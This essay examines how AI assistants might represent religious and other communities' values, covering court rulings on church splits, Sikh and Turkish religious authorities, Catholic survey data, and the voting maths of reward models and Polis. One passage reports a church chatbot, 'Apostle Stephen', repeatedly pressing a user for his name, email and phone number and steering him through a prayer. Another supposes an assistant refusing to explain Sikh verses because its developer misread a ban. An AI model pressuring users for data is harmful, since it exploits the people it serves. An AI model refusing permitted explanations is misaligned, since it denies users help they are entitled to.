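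The judgment was also unworkable. The Free Church had fewer than 30 ministers at first and could not run everything it had won, while large congregations faced losing the buildings they worshipped in. Parliament responded with the Churches (Scotland) Act 1905, which set up a commission to divide the property. Unlike the court, Parliament took account of how many people were on each side. In general, the Free Church got a building if at least a third of its congregation had stayed out of the union, and most of the rest went to the United Free Church.

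### Why American courts may not apply this test

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar test in *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969). Two congregations in Savannah, Georgia, had left the Presbyterian Church in the United States three years earlier, complaining that it had abandoned its original beliefs by, among other things, ordaining women and taking positions on political questions. Both sides claimed the buildings. Under Georgia law, the congregations held them in trust for the national church, but only as long as it kept to the doctrines it had when they joined.

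A jury found that the national church had departed from those doctrines, and Georgia's highest court upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The jury had to decide whether the church's teaching had changed substantially and whether the change concerned something sufficiently important. Both were religious questions, and the justices held that the First Amendment forbids civil courts to answer them. Courts could still settle property disputes by reading deeds in the ordinary way or, in some cases, by deferring to a church's own governing body.

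The congregations kept their buildings. When the case returned to Georgia, the state court held that the implied trust could not survive without the condition attached to it, so its ruling did not depend on whether the congregations were the more faithful Presbyterians.

The First Amendment restrains courts but not software companies, so a developer is legally free to decide which Presbyterian doctrines are fundamental. The Court's reasoning is still a useful warning. Changing how documents are ranked can require the same religious judgement the Savannah jury was asked to make, even if the change looks technical, and a developer will often make that judgement without hearing from either side.

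### Did the members agree to the text?

The best defence of relying on texts is that members joined on the terms written in them. Someone who becomes a Catholic as an adult, after months of instruction, has a good idea of what the church teaches. If she later rejects part of it, she has little reason to complain when an assistant reports the teaching accurately. Without a text, newcomers would also have no protection if the majority later changed the terms, which is roughly what the Free Church minority believed the majority had done through the union.

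This works well for converts and for monks who take vows under a written rule. It works less well for a forum where people click "I agree" without reading anything. Even careful readers may have agreed to different versions, since someone who joined the climbing forum in 2012 accepted a different rule page from someone who joined last year. Georgia's test was at least meant to address this by using the doctrine in force when each congregation joined the national church.

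The defence is much weaker for people born into a community. Fifty-seven years passed between the founding of the Free Church and the union, so many of its members must have grown up in it. Ministers and elders had to sign the church's confession of faith, but ordinary members did not. A person baptised as a baby in 1870 had not agreed to any terms. Staying as an adult does not necessarily mean accepting them, because people also stay for their families, their friends or the only church in the village. Surveys regularly find that many Catholics who disagree with official teaching still consider themselves Catholic.

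The House of Lords was deciding what to do with donations, and donors can reasonably expect people to use their money as promised. That is a better reason for looking to 1843 than members' consent. No such promise binds an assistant that is supposed to report what living members value. It can accurately tell a user that the 1983 Code permits cremation, but the Code can't establish what Catholics themselves believe.

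Some texts also provide for their own reinterpretation. The Westminster Confession, the Free Church's main statement of doctrine after the Bible, warns that church councils can err and that nobody should treat their decisions as the rule of faith. An assembly of churchmen wrote the Confession, so the warning presumably applies to it too. The standard deed for Free Church buildings anticipated a union with other churches, although the majority in *Overtoun* did not think this allowed the church to give up its principles. Lord Macnaghten, one of the two dissenters, asked whether the founders had created "a dead branch and not a living Church".

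The Church of Scotland later addressed this problem explicitly. Its Articles Declaratory, which Parliament recognised in 1921, give the church the right to interpret and amend them as long as it keeps to the first article, a short statement of Christian belief. But the church also interprets the first article. A member who joined on these terms agreed to let the church's governing bodies revise most of them. An assistant that followed this text would therefore have to keep checking what those bodies decide.

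## Leaders and official bodies

A governing body that can revise a community's texts can also answer questions their authors never considered, such as whether a filmmaker may use AI to generate the face of a religious founder. It can examine an assistant's answers and tell the developer which ones are wrong. Members who dislike its decision also know whom to blame, whereas few people outside a software company know why its retrieval system ranked one passage above another.

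A developer can give a model official decisions through written instructions or retrieval, and can ask officials to test the model's answers before release. Both depend on finding people with a good claim to speak for the community. Some leaders hold office through a procedure the community recognises, while others owe their position to a state. A company can also invite people it considers knowledgeable, who may then influence a model without holding any office.

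Even leaders whose authority is undisputed may want an assistant to do more than describe members' values accurately. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria and claims almost 9 million members, has a chatbot called "Apostle Stephen". In Asia Times (2026), the researcher Adam Fenton describes asking it about congregations in Coventry. The chatbot first required his name, email address and phone number. When he declined, it led him through a prayer for salvation and then asked for these details again.

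### What the Sikh order covers

Fenton and his colleague Chris Shannahan found only two official interventions on AI by religious bodies. One was the Vatican's Rome Call of 2020, which promoted ethical principles for AI. The other was what they call a "worldwide ban" on generative AI depicting the Sikh gurus and scriptures. They attribute it to the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages Sikh temples in Punjab and nearby areas. They were surprised that a Sikh chatbot, KhalsaGPT, existed despite the ban, and reported that its makers had stopped active work on it. However, the SGPC does not seem to have banned the chatbot, and its makers do not seem to have been complying with a ban.

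The order that mentions AI most explicitly came from the Akal Takht in Amritsar, the highest seat of worldly authority in Sikhism. On 28 December 2025, its acting Jathedar (head), Giani Kuldip Singh Gargajj, and four other senior clergy prohibited the use of AI, animation or cinematic imitation to portray the gurus, their families, Sikh warriors and martyrs, or sacred ceremonies. They also reaffirmed earlier SGPC resolutions and required SGPC approval for any film about Sikh history, according to Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025). PTC News' *Anand Karaj to be held only in gurdwaras* (2025) also reports a ban on AI-generated videos and films. Neither report mentions chatbots or AI-written text.

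The SGPC's policy on films has changed direction. It passed a resolution against actors playing the gurus in 2003 but allowed an animated film about the tenth guru's sons in 2014. A sub-committee extended the ban to animation in 2019, as ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* reports. The SGPC (2022) then prohibited all film portrayals of the gurus and their families "till further decision", citing repeated objections from Sikh congregations and societies.

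In July 2025, the SGPC objected to AI-generated misinformation about Sikh scripture and history (Moudgil, 2025, *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*). It contacted the operators of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other AI systems, according to The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over wrong information*. In February 2026, it set up an expert panel on the subject (NewsDrum, *SGPC sets up panel to look into distortion of religious text*).

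Harmeet Shah Singh, one of the panel's eight members, explains his own position in The Tribune's *Task before Sikh Panth*. He objects to Sikh-branded chatbots that invent verses and present them as scripture, and he wants clear limits on this. But he supports tools that retrieve passages from approved sources, because they direct people back to the original text. In his view, a Sikh assistant could be acceptable if its developers built it carefully.

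KhalsaGPT's makers released it in 2023 as an experimental, text-only tool for learning about Sikhism. They told Fenton and Shannahan that between 2023 and 2024 they became worried about inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters. They stopped selling accounts and new access about two years before the article appeared in June 2026. That was well over a year before the December 2025 order, which apparently didn't cover text chatbots. They say they respect the SGPC and would revive the project only with guidance from recognised Sikh institutions.

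Other developers have continued to work on chatbots. Asia Samachar's *Sikh GPT in early testing phase, says promoter* (2026) reported that a separate chatbot, Sikh GPT, was in early testing in January 2026, when its promoter asked scholars for guidance. The outlet had earlier reported serious errors in the chatbot's content.

A developer who relied on the phrase "worldwide ban" might make an AI assistant for Sikhs refuse to explain a verse, though the clergy did not forbid that. A developer who followed the order as the Indian reports describe it would block generated images of the gurus but still allow text, at least until the panel makes a recommendation.

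### Who stands behind the order

The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) has a better claim to represent Sikhs than most bodies a developer could consult, because Sikhs elect most of its members. A 1925 Indian law created the committee, and voters choose 159 of its 180 members, according to ThePrint's *How SGPC, the ‘mini parliament of Sikhs’, conducts elections* (2024). Almost 5.2 million people registered for the 2011 election, and about 63 percent of them voted.

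The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) is supposed to hold a general election every five years, but it has not held one since 2011. By 2024, almost 30 of the members elected in 2011 had died. Only Sikhs in Punjab, Himachal Pradesh and Chandigarh can vote, so the large Sikh communities in Britain and Canada cannot. In 2016, India's parliament withdrew the vote from Sehajdhari Sikhs, who practise the religion but do not always keep its outward signs, such as unshorn hair. The president of a party that represents them told ThePrint that many people now see the SGPC as speaking for only a small section of Sikhs.

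The existing members still choose a president every year. Harjinder Singh Dhami has won six consecutive terms, most recently as the choice of Sukhbir Singh Badal, leader of the Shiromani Akali Dal party (Hindustan Times, *Dhami re-elected SGPC president for 6th consecutive term*). Giani Harpreet Singh, a former head of the Akal Takht, alleges that Badal's party and the national government are delaying elections to keep the current leaders in control. He has a political reason to make this claim because he now leads a rival party (The Tribune, *Giani Harpreet Singh announces November 20 protest in Delhi*). The SGPC itself has called for timely elections.

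These defects in the SGPC's mandate are serious, but they don't show that most Sikhs reject the film ban. Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the committee had become too strict, but that it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who object to such portrayals. The YouTuber Dhruv Rathee also cited viewers' beliefs when he withdrew an AI-animated video about the tenth guru in 2025. But complaints come from the people who mind most, so they can't replace an overdue election.

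Some Sikhs accept the Akal Takht's ban on films about Sikh gurus and martyrs but dispute how the clergy reached it. The SGPC appointed the acting Jathedar who led the December meeting, according to Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s*. The outlet quotes one critic, Malkit Singh, who agreed with the ban but wanted leaders to return to the traditional Sikh way of making decisions. He also complained that the SGPC was showing an animated film about a guru's sons in villages. An assistant could avoid taking a side by saying that the Akal Takht prohibited such films in December 2025. The order alone doesn't support the broader claim that Sikhs believe such films are wrong.

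### A religious directorate run by a state

Turkey's Diyanet, or Presidency of Religious Affairs, is a government body that manages mosques, employs imams and issues fatwas (opinions on Islamic law). Under the constitution, it must stay out of politics and aim at national solidarity. It can therefore speak with legal authority about the state's religious policy, but the country's president, not Turkish Muslims, appoints its head.

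The political scientist François Mabille argues that the texts behind any religious AI act as an implicit canon. He believes, for example, that a Turkish "Diyanet AI" reproduces the official version of Hanafi Sunnism, one of the four main Sunni schools of law, and helps Turkey to standardise doctrine and spread a state-approved Islam. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025) summarises his argument.

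The Diyanet's description of its e-Diyanet app doesn't confirm that claim. It promotes the Qur'an, hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad), thousands of existing fatwas, and a hotline for new questions. The app launched in August 2025 and later reached 882,000 users, according to Daily Sabah's *E-Diyanet mobile application nears 1M users in Türkiye*. A searchable collection of rulings can spread official doctrine without a language model.

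*Yapay Zekâ Teknolojilerinin Fetva Hizmetlerine Potansiyel Katkıları* (Çelik, 2025) examines what AI could contribute to the Diyanet's fatwa service, which suggests that using AI there was still mainly a prospect when the paper appeared in May 2025. Mabille may have had a different or newer product in mind, but his claim is best treated as unconfirmed until someone identifies that product and tests its answers.

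His prediction about doctrine is easier to believe, since an assistant built on the Diyanet's fatwas would give the Diyanet's answers. These would sometimes cover more than one school, because the fatwas often note where the Shafi'i school, which many Kurds follow, differs from the Hanafi. A stronger reason for concern is the treatment of Alevis, a large religious minority whose main places of worship are cemevis rather than mosques. In *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had discriminated against Alevis by denying them religious services it provided to Sunnis. A "Turkish Muslim" assistant that relied on the Diyanet could describe state teaching correctly and still give a poor account of Alevi beliefs.

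### Religious thinkers invited by Anthropic

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business to a two-day meeting about Claude. The participants included Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, and Meghan Sullivan, a professor at Notre Dame, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on AI ethics, received his invitation by email. In late April, Anthropic met people from several traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and Greek Orthodoxy.

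The March discussions covered how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God". Anthropic also wanted help with the constitution it uses to train Claude. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that religions have thought about moral formation for thousands of years. That experience is a good reason to ask religious scholars for advice, whether or not they represent anyone.

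None of the participants quoted in Scientific American claims to have spoken for a church. But Green said that the organisers billed the meeting as the first of several with "representatives" of different religious and philosophical traditions, according to a news report carried by Beliefnet (2026). On Salkin's account, that label could itself help make the participants spokespeople.

Scientific American reports no specific change to Claude or its constitution resulting from the meetings. Green thought Anthropic might test some religious ideas to see if they improved the model's behaviour, but said participants weren't sure what would happen to their advice. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development* quotes a participant who said that some Anthropic staff did not want to rule out having moral duties to Claude, while others found that idea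 unhelpful. A spokesperson said the company was working to include more groups.

Some participants initially wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*. Green came away convinced that the staff were sincere. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz suggests that judging what such companies do may make more sense than guessing at their motives. There is still very little to judge. A Sikh who wanted to object to the advice given in April would need to know what it was and whether Anthropic had followed it.

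This matters less when a company is only looking for good ideas for a general-purpose model. But if Anthropic wanted Claude to tell users what Sikhs believe, it would need a much better basis than a conversation with the Sikhs it happened to invite.

### How American courts choose between factions

A developer who defers to leaders has another problem when two sets of leaders claim to speak for the same community. American courts have faced a similar problem in disputes over church buildings.

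*Watson v. Jones* (1872) concerned a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville, Kentucky, that split after the Civil War. The denomination's General Assembly had told churches not to admit Southerners who had voluntarily aided the rebellion, or who believed slavery was a divine institution, unless they repented. Part of the congregation and much of the regional leadership rejected this. The presbytery (regional council) split into two bodies, each claiming to be the real one, and the General Assembly recognised the one loyal to it. The U.S. Supreme Court awarded the building to that side. It refused to consider whether the Assembly had departed from the church's original doctrine, the question on which British judges later decided *Overtoun*.

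Justice Samuel Miller's opinion makes the answer depend on how a church governs itself:

- If the church has a hierarchy, courts accept the decisions of its highest body on doctrine, discipline and church law.
- If the congregation is independent and decides by majority, the majority keeps the property.
- If an independent congregation has given control to particular officers, the property goes to those who remain with its recognised leadership.

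Miller argued that people who join a church implicitly consent to its government, and that judges know less about a church's law than its own officials do. The argument from consent is weak when applied to people born into a church, as it is with canonical texts. The argument from knowledge is stronger, and it applies at least as well to software developers, who are poorly placed to judge which of two synods has correctly understood the Westminster Confession.

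*Jones v. Wolf* (1979) allowed states to use another method. In 1973, the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia, voted by 164 to 94 to leave its denomination for a more conservative one. A commission appointed by the presbytery declared that the 94 were the true congregation. Georgia's courts examined the deeds, state law, the local church's charter and the denomination's constitution. They found nothing that gave the denomination an interest in the property and ruled for the 164.

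The Supreme Court approved this method by five votes to four, provided that judges kept to the *Hull Church* ban on interpreting doctrine. If a deed or charter depends on a religious question, judges must defer to the church's own authorities. The justices sent the case back because the Georgia courts had not explained why the majority represented the congregation. They said a state could presume that the majority did, unless the church's rules or other evidence showed otherwise. Georgia's highest court then ruled for the majority again.

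The four dissenters thought this could override a form of government that church members had chosen. The majority answered that churches could avoid the problem by stating in advance, in their deeds or charters, who should get the property after a split. This is sensible advice for anyone starting a community today, but it doesn't help communities that didn't anticipate the dispute.

A developer building an assistant for Vineville in 1973 would have got opposite answers from the two approaches. Under *Watson*, the presbytery's commission would decide, and the assistant would follow the 94. Under the Georgia method, the developer would check whether the charter or bylaws gave anyone the power to state the congregation's position. The assistant would follow that person or body if there was one, and the 164 otherwise.

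As in *Overtoun*, a ruling about a building doesn't show what members believe, so these rules can help a developer decide only who may issue an official position.

### When there is no highest body

Under *Watson*, a developer has nothing to defer to if no office has decided the question. The Church of England has bishops and a General Synod, but its AI adviser, Simon Cross, told Fenton and Shannahan that detailed central rules on AI would be unwise because local needs differ. He prefers general principles that each community can apply. An assistant would misrepresent this approach if it presented one parish's policy as the whole church's.

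The climbing forum has no hierarchy. If it split over soloing photographs, then under *Watson* the developer would follow the majority, and would again have to decide who counts as a member. Under *Jones*, the developer would look to the forum's legal documents. The only relevant one might be the registration of its web address, which could favour a founder who hasn't climbed for ten years.

The rule in *Watson* also depends on people agreeing about which body is highest. In Louisville, the General Assembly sat above both presbyteries and could choose between them. But in November 2015, a large gathering of Sikhs near Amritsar declared the Jathedar of the Akal Takht removed and named Jagtar Singh Hawara to replace him. Hawara was in prison for his part in the assassination of Punjab's chief minister. The organisers called the gathering a Sarbat Khalsa, a traditional assembly that can speak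 for all Sikhs, but the SGPC rejected its decisions. Deferring to the highest Sikh authority would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who held that authority.

A developer could try to settle who holds the office by consulting documents, as in *Jones*. Indian law gives the SGPC control of the temples it manages, which is a practical reason to treat its appointee as the officeholder. People who think the Sarbat Khalsa is supreme could reasonably reply that Indian law has no authority over who leads the Sikhs.

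### Elite capture

Even undisputed leaders may be unlike the people they lead. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò borrows a term that development researchers use when well-off people gain control of aid meant for a whole population. He thinks something similar happens when institutions try to listen to marginalised groups. They defer to whichever members are already present in their discussions, but people usually need education, money or connections to get there. Members with these advantages tend to be unlike most of the group, so deferring to them can leave everyone else as unheard as before.

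Táíwò accepts that experience gives people knowledge, but he objects when an institution treats someone as having had an experience just because others in the same group have had it. Inviting a wider range of groups doesn't solve this. Anthropic's April meeting included more religions than the March one, but a Sikh whom a Californian company knows how to find may have little in common with a Sikh farmer in Punjab.

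Official bodies have the same problem. Harmeet Shah Singh, the communications and advocacy director of a British Sikh charity, met the SGPC's president and the Jathedar on the charity's behalf before joining the AI panel. His concerns about invented scripture seem well founded, and he may be an excellent choice. But British Sikhs can't vote in SGPC elections, so such access is one of the few ways they can influence the committee, and it favours people who work for organisations. Harpreet Singh makes the cruder accusation that 40 to 50 percent of SGPC members have relatives working in its schools and temples. He wants an impartial inquiry, which would be a better basis for judging the claim than his word.

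A defender of official bodies can accept much of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. If a developer distrusts the SGPC and consults a few Sikh academics instead, those academics also gained their positions through education and connections, and ordinary Sikhs cannot remove them. Táíwò wants people to build institutions that serve those outside the room, and an existing office that members can reform may be a reasonable place to start. The SGPC's critics can point to its overdue election as a broken legal obligation, protest outside a temple near India's parliament, and go to court over who may vote. They have no comparable election to demand when a company chooses whom to invite to a meeting.

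This is a good reply when members can hold the office to account, but it gets weaker each year the SGPC goes without an election. A developer who relies on a body like this should at least have the assistant name it, give the date of the decision, and say when members could last vote its leaders out.

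## Majorities: surveys, votes and averaged preferences

A developer who doubts that a community's leaders speak for its members can ask the members. A majority result is easy to understand, and if researchers can find the members who never post, a good survey gives them the same weight as those who post every day. Upvotes are also a kind of poll, but the keenest members dominate it. Even a perfect count doesn't settle whether the majority's opinions are the community's values. In addition, some methods that seem to follow the majority actually do something else.

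### What American Catholics told Pew

The Catholic Church teaches that contraception and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) are wrong and that only men can be priests. Most American Catholics want the church to allow contraception, IVF and women priests, according to *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (Tevington and Smith, 2025), which draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,787 Catholics in February 2025. Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population.

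The table shows the percentage who favoured each change, by how often they attend services.

| The church should... | All | At least weekly | Once or twice a month | A few times a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow birth control | 84% | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Allow IVF | 83% | 71% | 74% | 90% |
| Let women become deacons | 68% | 54% | 62% | 76% |
| Let women become priests | 59% | 41% | 47% | 70% |
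| Be more inclusive, even if some teachings change | 60% | 42% | 58% | 69% |

A majority of every subgroup that Tevington and Smith analysed, including Republicans and weekly Mass attenders, favoured birth control and IVF, so an assistant could safely say that most American Catholics disagree with official teaching on both. On women priests, the majority depends on who is counted. Most people who call themselves Catholic are in favour, but 56 percent of weekly attenders, who make up only about three in ten Catholics, are opposed. A developer who handed out questionnaires after Mass could therefore report the opposite of what Pew found. The figures in the middle column are much less certain than the others because they come from 166 people and have a margin of error of about 10 points.

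Pew admits that its simple wording made its questions somewhat less accurate. The church doesn't object to couples avoiding pregnancy by abstaining on fertile days, so "allow Catholics to use birth control" slightly misdescribes the dispute. Father Thomas Gaunt, who directs a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, thought the IVF question could also have been more precise, according to The Dialog. The answers are also imperfect evidence of values, because Pew asked what the church should allow, and someone can want the church to allow IVF while still thinking it wrong.

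Opinions also change. Support for women priests fell from 64 percent in February 2024 to 59 percent a year later, a statistically significant drop (Pew Research Center, 2025). An assistant that quotes a survey should give its date.

### The sense of the faithful

In Catholic teaching, ordinary believers share an instinct for religious truth called the *sensus fidei*, or sense of the faith. In *Sensus Fidei in the Life of the Church* (Holy See, 2014), the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians, denies that this sense is the same as majority opinion, even among Catholics, so surveys of believers do not automatically carry religious authority.

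The commission argues that opinion often reflects the passing mood of a culture, and that those who truly lived the faith have often been a minority. Its examples include the first Christians and the early Franciscans, whom some bishops and theologians distrusted. To take part in the sense of the faith, it says, believers must listen to scripture, accept the proper role of reason, heed the church's teaching authority, seek holiness and help to build up the church. Holiness would be hard to measure in a survey like Pew's, though Pew could ask people how often they go to Mass.

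People can reject a church teaching and still meet the condition about heeding it, because the commission asks for attentiveness and a willingness to listen. The commission also accepts that when most of the faithful reject a decision, the fault may lie with either side. Their faith may be weak, or the authorities may have decided without properly considering their experience. But the commission gives no test for telling these cases apart, and in practice the authorities would probably be the ones to judge.

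Reformers appeal to the same idea. A newspaper editorial quoted by Aleteia (2014) argued that the faithful had already accepted women's ordination after prayer and study, and cited "countless conversations in parish halls, lecture halls and family gatherings". Both sides thus hold that considered assent matters more than a simple majority, but they disagree about whether the faithful have given it.

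Among Pew's Catholic respondents, weekly attenders come closest to meeting the commission's conditions, since the document calls participation in the liturgy the key to sharing in the church's tradition. Of these attenders, 72 percent would allow birth control. They would be hard to dismiss as people who have drifted away, although regular attendance is only a small part of what the commission requires.

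The survey shows that most American Catholics don't oppose contraception. It can't show what the church teaches or, by the church's own account, what the faith requires. An assistant can report the teaching and the percentage separately, with a source for each, and avoid "Catholics believe", which could mean either.

Similar objections arise in communities without any theology. Veterans of the climbing forum might say that only people who have seen a bad fall understand what the forum stands for. A developer who counts every member equally rejects this view and assumes that a community's values are whatever most of its members currently prefer. That assumption is reasonable for a hobby forum with no settled view of the matter, but much harder to justify for a church that explicitly rejects it.

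### How preference training adds people up

A developer could avoid percentages by having members compare pairs of answers and training a model on their choices. The model doesn't necessarily follow the majority, even though the process resembles a vote.

In the standard method, a reward model gives every possible answer a single score, u. It assumes that the scores determine how often people prefer one answer to another:

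chance that a judge prefers a to b = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. The formula suits people who share one opinion and express it a little inconsistently. When people disagree, the reward model can't distinguish disagreement from inconsistency, because its training data includes the answers but not who judged them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that long predates AI.

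An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. (The paper's version also compares each answer with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose 100 members of the climbing forum consider three replies to a newcomer who asks about soloing:

- A: Nobody should ever solo.
- B: Experienced climbers can decide for themselves, but nobody should encourage a beginner.
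- C: Every climber should aspire to solo.

Sixty members prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Reply | Share preferring it to the other replies | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

Reply B gets the highest score, although 60 percent of members put A first. The scores that best fit these comparisons imply that about 58 percent of members prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. Because the reward model gives each reply a single score, it can't represent both B's narrow loss to A and its unanimous win over C, so it gets both partly wrong.

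A community might sensibly choose B as a reply that everyone can accept, since nobody ranks it last and 40 members rank A last. But B wins only because C is on the list, even though every member thinks C is worse than B. Without C, members would choose A over B by 60 to 40. In preference training, a language model often writes the candidate replies, so the result can depend on which bad answers it happens to produce.

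The Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 members who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would be 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B. They would get their first choice, but they would also teach the reward model that urging everyone to solo is better than the careful reply. That could matter a great deal the next time the model compares two similar answers.

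Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a small annoyance, but some poorer students miss information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against giving more weight to strong feelings, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

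The Borda result assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the result describes a tendency. A developer still shouldn't say that a model trained on members' comparisons follows the majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, since a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing the model which judgements were which. One version of their model attributed 11 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained only on the helpfulness judgements, 23 percent when trained only on the harmlessness judgements, and 47 percent when trained on both. A developer might use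 this method to find questions on which a community is split, but it can't show who disagrees with whom.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Letting members vote directly on each question avoids the Borda count but creates a different problem when the questions are connected. Suppose three members of the climbing forum vote on whether to ban photographs of soloing. They all agree that a ban is justified if and only if both the photographs encourage beginners and the forum should remove whatever encourages beginners.

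| | Do the photographs encourage beginners to solo? | Should the forum remove whatever encourages beginners to solo? | Should it ban the photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The forum has decided that the photographs encourage beginners, that it should remove anything that encourages beginners, and that the photographs should stay.

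In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions.

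If a developer put the forum's three majority decisions into an assistant's instructions, the instructions would contradict each other. The assistant might defend or condemn the photographs, depending on which instruction had more influence on that reply. The forum could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the ban that follows from them. It could also vote only on the ban, which would fail, and leave members to their own reasons. Both procedures are defensible, so whoever chooses between them decides the dispute.

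Voting on the reasons has an advantage if the assistant has to explain the forum's position as well as state it, because the explanation will support the conclusion. But the assistant would then announce a ban that two of the three members oppose.

### Requiring support from every group

Polis, an online consultation tool, is another way to handle a divided membership. Participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own for others to vote on. The software groups people who voted similarly and looks for statements that every group supports. This measure of support across groups, usually called group-informed consensus, comes from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*.

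The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the tool, explains the calculation. For each group, estimate the chance that a random member agrees with the statement, then multiply the estimates together:

score = product, over all groups, of (agreeing members + 1) / (voting members + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted and keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. If all three voters in a group oppose a statement, they multiply its score by 0.20, whereas 30 unanimous opponents would multiply it by 0.03.

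Suppose the climbing forum has one group of 70 members and another of 30, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Support in group of 70 | Support in group of 30 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all photographs of soloing | 63 | 3 | 66% | 64/72 × 4/32 = 0.11 |
| Put a warning on them | 42 | 18 | 60% | 43/72 × 19/32 = 0.35 |

The ban would win a simple majority vote because it has six more supporters than the warning. The warning scores much higher on group-informed consensus because the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects the ban.

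That result depends on how the groups are drawn. If the forum instead divided the same 100 people by age into two groups of 50, and each statement had equal support in both, the ban would score 0.43 and the warning 0.36, without anyone changing their vote. With all 100 people in a single group, the ban would again score higher, by 0.66 to 0.60.

Polis derives its groups from the votes themselves, so an organiser can't simply choose convenient ones. But the number of groups depends partly on the software's settings. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that the program sorts people into between two and five groups, with a lower maximum when there are few people to sort. It never produces a single group, even if the participants mostly agree. It also starts each new grouping from the previous one as votes come in, so the final groups may depend partly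 on the order in which people voted.

The scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 60 percent support in every group scores about 0.36 with two groups but only 0.08 with five, so a developer can't use the same cut-off for every community.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) rewards agreement across groups by using the lowest level of approval in any group instead of multiplying the levels. This can produce a different winner. For example, if 95 percent of one group and 45 percent of another support one statement, and 60 percent of each group support a second, multiplying favors the first by 0.43 to 0.36, setting aside the added 1 and 2. Using the lowest approval favors the second by 60 percent to 45. Choosing the second seems closer to what most people mean by consensus, since more than half of one group doesn't support the first.

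### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) said they believed the resulting model was the first trained on principles collected this way.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, except that everyone had to be at least slightly familiar with generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because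 the model had no way to do so.

Polis found two groups, which the paper's chart puts at 708 and 386 people. These add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which they call group-aware consensus. They selected statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 is demanding, because a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent of each to agree with it.

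They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them similarly helpful. Raters slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

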